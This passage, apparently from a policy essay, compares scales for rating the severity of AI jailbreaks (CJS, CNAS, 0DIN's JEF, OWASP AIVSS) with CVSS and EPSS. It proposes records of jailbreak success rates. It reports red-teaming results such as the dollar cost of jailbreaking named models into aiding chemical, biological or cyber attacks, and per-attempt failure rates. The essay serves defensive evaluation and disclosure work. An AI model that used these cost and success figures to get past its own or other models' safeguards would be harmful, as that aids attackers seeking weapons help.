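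A CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models in cyberattacks, so a serious jailbreak's level could fall to zero within months without the developer fixing anything.

The comparison is reasonable for deciding whether one more fix would reduce harm now, but it works badly when several developers use it at once. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and each has an unfixed jailbreak. Each jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other four models, so all five score zero and no company has a reason to fix its own. Attackers still have the capability, and if four of the companies fixed their models, the remaining jailbreak would become severe.

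In July 2026, FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether that covers only what a rival's model does normally or also what it does after a $300 jailbreak. On the second reading, the weak safeguards on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 would lower the scores of jailbreaks of Anthropic's models. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by publishing a score under each reading.

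The one exploit Amazon demonstrated in its jailbreak of Fable 5 would presumably score zero, since weaker models could reproduce it, but the same technique might score higher on code that nobody had examined. A scorer who looks only at the report's examples could therefore assign a different level from one who tests the technique further. The draft scale would not have resolved the dispute with the government unless both sides had first agreed on what to test.

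Scoring also depends on what the developer meant to block. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It tries to block nearly all requests in the first two, such as writing ransomware or testing a network for ways to break in. It excludes some things entirely, including techniques that make Claude reveal its system prompt. Anthropic may change the lists, and if a developer moved an activity to the benign list, a technique that got the model to do it would no longer count as a jailbreak.

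### Other scales

CNAS also proposes four axes, but gives no numbers for them. 0DIN's staff rank jailbreaks with a formula set out in its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. All three scales include range, but they differ on most other criteria.

| What is measured | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer to an attacker | Capability gain | Unlocks | Fidelity, in part |
| Range of forbidden requests | Breadth | Universality | Retargetability |
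| Effort needed to use the technique | Ease of weaponisation | – | – |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| Length of task it survives | – | Depth | – |
| Number of models affected | – | – | Blast radius |

CNAS uses "depth" to describe whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. This is a useful addition because a cyberattack can take many steps, and a jailbreak that fails after the first may be of little help. "Diffusion" ranges from a single sophisticated team to a prompt that anyone can copy. It distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a ready-made prompt, which is consistent with the argument for releasing them at different times.

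The JEF score runs from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested AI companies whose models are affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of forbidden subjects on which the technique works, and F is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 when it affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and gets answers of 80% quality.

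The formula has no rule like the one for zero capability gain, so it can produce strange rankings. A jailbreak that made every model give useless answers on every subject would score 7. One that made a single model give perfect instructions for a nerve agent, but worked on nothing else, would score about 3.5 if 0DIN tested five companies and 31 models. 0DIN's bounty rules prevent the worst of these rankings, because 0DIN accepts a submission only if the answers reach 70% or 80% on its tests. But R still gives reproducing the opening of a Harry Potter book, one of the five test subjects, the same weight as anthrax.

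An advantage of JEF is that another group with the same models and tests could recalculate the score and compare the results. Its developers don't accept a jailbreak that works only on models from xAI, Mistral or Cohere, because they found while designing JEF that those models were too willing to break the rules anyway.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security mistakes, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. AIVSS covers much more than jailbreaks, including tampering with training data, and focuses first on AI agents. Resilient Cyber argues that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model that controls a company's production systems are entirely different risks. CJS would give both the same score because it rates the technique. A company that installs an agent needs to know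 the risk to its own system, so it will have to add that assessment itself. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't, since most never did with CVSS.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These resemble three of the axes in the draft by Anthropic, which belongs to the Forum. If the companies now use the Forum's version, their ratings will at least be comparable.

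### What CVSS scores failed to predict

CVSS rates how easily an attacker can reach a flaw, what the attacker needs to exploit it, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that damages none of the three scores 0. Under a literal reading of the formula, a jailbreak that gave out nerve agent instructions would therefore score 0, however dangerous the instructions were, which is the best reason for having a separate scale.

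But organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, and the scores predicted poorly which flaws attackers would use. A new scale could easily repeat this weakness. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, compared it with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. The comparison covered 139,473 vulnerabilities as of October 2023, and attackers exploited 3,852 of them in the following month.

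| Rule for choosing what to fix | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of fixes that were needed | Share of exploited flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 65.2% | 63.2% |

Choosing flaws at random would have been right 2.8% of the time, so a high CVSS score improved the odds only slightly. The EPSS rule required less than a twentieth as much work as the CVSS rule but missed about twice as many exploited flaws (1,417). An organisation with a lot to lose might therefore prefer to do the extra work or choose a lower threshold.

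EPSS can make such predictions because security companies observe attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, EPSS uses more than 1,400 features of each flaw, and its third version performed 82% better than earlier ones. It doesn't account for the circumstances of the organisation using it, such as whether the faulty program runs the payroll.

In 2019, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems reachable from the internet and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, with severity based on CVSS. Resilient Cyber reports that a newer directive, BOD 26-04, has replaced CVSS-based deadlines with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC is a decision tree that produces a decision about how urgently to act instead of a number. The decision is based on whether attackers are already exploiting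 the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it gives them and how important the affected system is. The method needs good information about every flaw, which Resilient Cyber notes is still incomplete.

CJS is much closer to CVSS than to EPSS or SSVC. Discoverability gives some idea of how many people could use a jailbreak, but the basic calculation doesn't include how many do. Developers of hosted models could measure actual use from their request records. They could count how often each known technique appeared in the next 30 days and, after a year, check whether techniques rated CJS-3 had led to more misuse than those rated CJS-1. If not, they would need to change the axes.

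When a single misuse could be catastrophic, someone has to judge a jailbreak's danger before there is evidence of misuse, and a severity scale helps make that judgement explicit. No developer should wait for an attempted biological attack before fixing the jailbreak that made it possible. For common, less damaging misuse, counting attempts would probably be a better guide to what to fix next.

### Who should score

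Developers benefit from low scores. A low score means less bad publicity and less pressure to accept false positives, and it may determine whether the developer has to act at all, as with Anthropic's promise of immediate measures against the most severe jailbreaks. The rule against lowering a calculated CJS level gives some protection, but not much if the developer also chose the four scores used to calculate it.

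Developers also know the most, because they can see who is using a technique and test it on several versions of a model, so leaving them out would be a mistake. Other scorers have interests of their own. Finders gain money or attention from a high score, and a rival may gain customers. Amazon, whose report led to the suspension of Fable 5, is also helping to draft the industry's scale, according to Quartz (2026).

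CNAS proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency assess severity. They have the expertise, and could compare a jailbreak with secret tools unknown to a private scorer. But the government would then be assessing the evidence for its own restrictions. If a certain severity level automatically triggered export controls, everyone involved would have a much stronger reason to dispute the score, and the axes would be harder to apply honestly.

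Resilient Cyber suggests an existing standards organisation, preferably OWASP. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation is not neutral. The founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, which gives AIVSS a wider base than a scale drafted by developers and their business partners. The largest developers seem to prefer a different approach. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body, free of government oversight, by early 2027. A common body could stop them using incompatible scales, but they would still be grading themselves.

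Even disinterested scorers are inconsistent. Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 59 people to rate vulnerabilities they had already rated once, and 68% gave different severity ratings the second time, even though CVSS had detailed instructions and had been in use for nearly two decades. The first test of any jailbreak scale should therefore be whether different people get the same result. Three teams could independently score the same 20 reports. If their scores often differed by two levels, it would hardly matter which team was in charge of scoring.

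Measurement could settle much of the disagreement. To measure capability gain, an independent laboratory could give one group of testers the jailbroken model and another group the best tools already available, then compare how many flaws each group found in the same unfamiliar code. The developer and the finder could comment on the result. The laboratory should publish the score on each axis as well as the total, so that a bank could give more weight to cyberattacks on many targets and a government could give more weight to the work of experts.

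### A record for a distributional flaw

A severity score describes what a jailbreak could do when it works. For a distributional flaw, users also need to know how often the jailbreak works and whether that rate is still current. The fields of a CVE entry can be adapted to record both.

| CVE entry | Record for a distributional flaw |
|---|---|
| Product | Model, classifiers and system prompt tested |
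| Description of the error | Class of attack and a fixed set of test requests |
| Affected versions | Failure rate for each version, with its uncertainty |
| Fixed version | Date of the last test and of the next one |

Some organisations already publish parts of such a record. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, had published 78 model reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by late November 2026. For chemical and biological weapons, the tracker gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The figure for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon (report dated 18 November) and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November). If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts on the first model and 49 on the second. These figures let users compare the two models directly, which CVE entries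 would not allow.

Uncertainty about the success rate matters most when someone wants to know whether a fix worked. Suppose 14 of 1,000 test attacks succeed. The measured rate is 1.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.3%. If eight of another 1,000 attacks succeed after the fix, the rate seems to have nearly halved, but chance could easily explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving, the developer would need about 3,300 attacks before the fix and the same number after it. A record that gave only the two percentages would make the evidence for the fix look stronger than it was.

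Test requests have to stay private, because a developer could otherwise train its model on them and lower the measured rate without making the model much safer. Gray Swan keeps its own private for this reason. Secrecy makes the results harder to check, so a second organisation should hold a copy and be able to repeat the test. Any set of requests will also go out of date as new kinds of attack appear. When testers add new requests, they should run the old and new sets on the same model, so that nobody mistakes a harder test for a worse model.

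The record should include the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, since a developer can always reduce failures by blocking more requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures both failures and refusals of harmless requests. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. The company keeps the launch results on one page and updates a separate leaderboard, so readers can still see the original findings. A database should list the two kinds of error separately, because a single index can hide which one has changed.

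Testers should repeat the test after every change to the model or its classifiers, and also at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, because new attacks can weaken an unchanged defence. If a test is overdue, the entry should list the current rate as unknown. Only the developer of a hosted model can rerun an old version, so the developer would have to keep that version available to testers for a while in case anyone disputed a figure.
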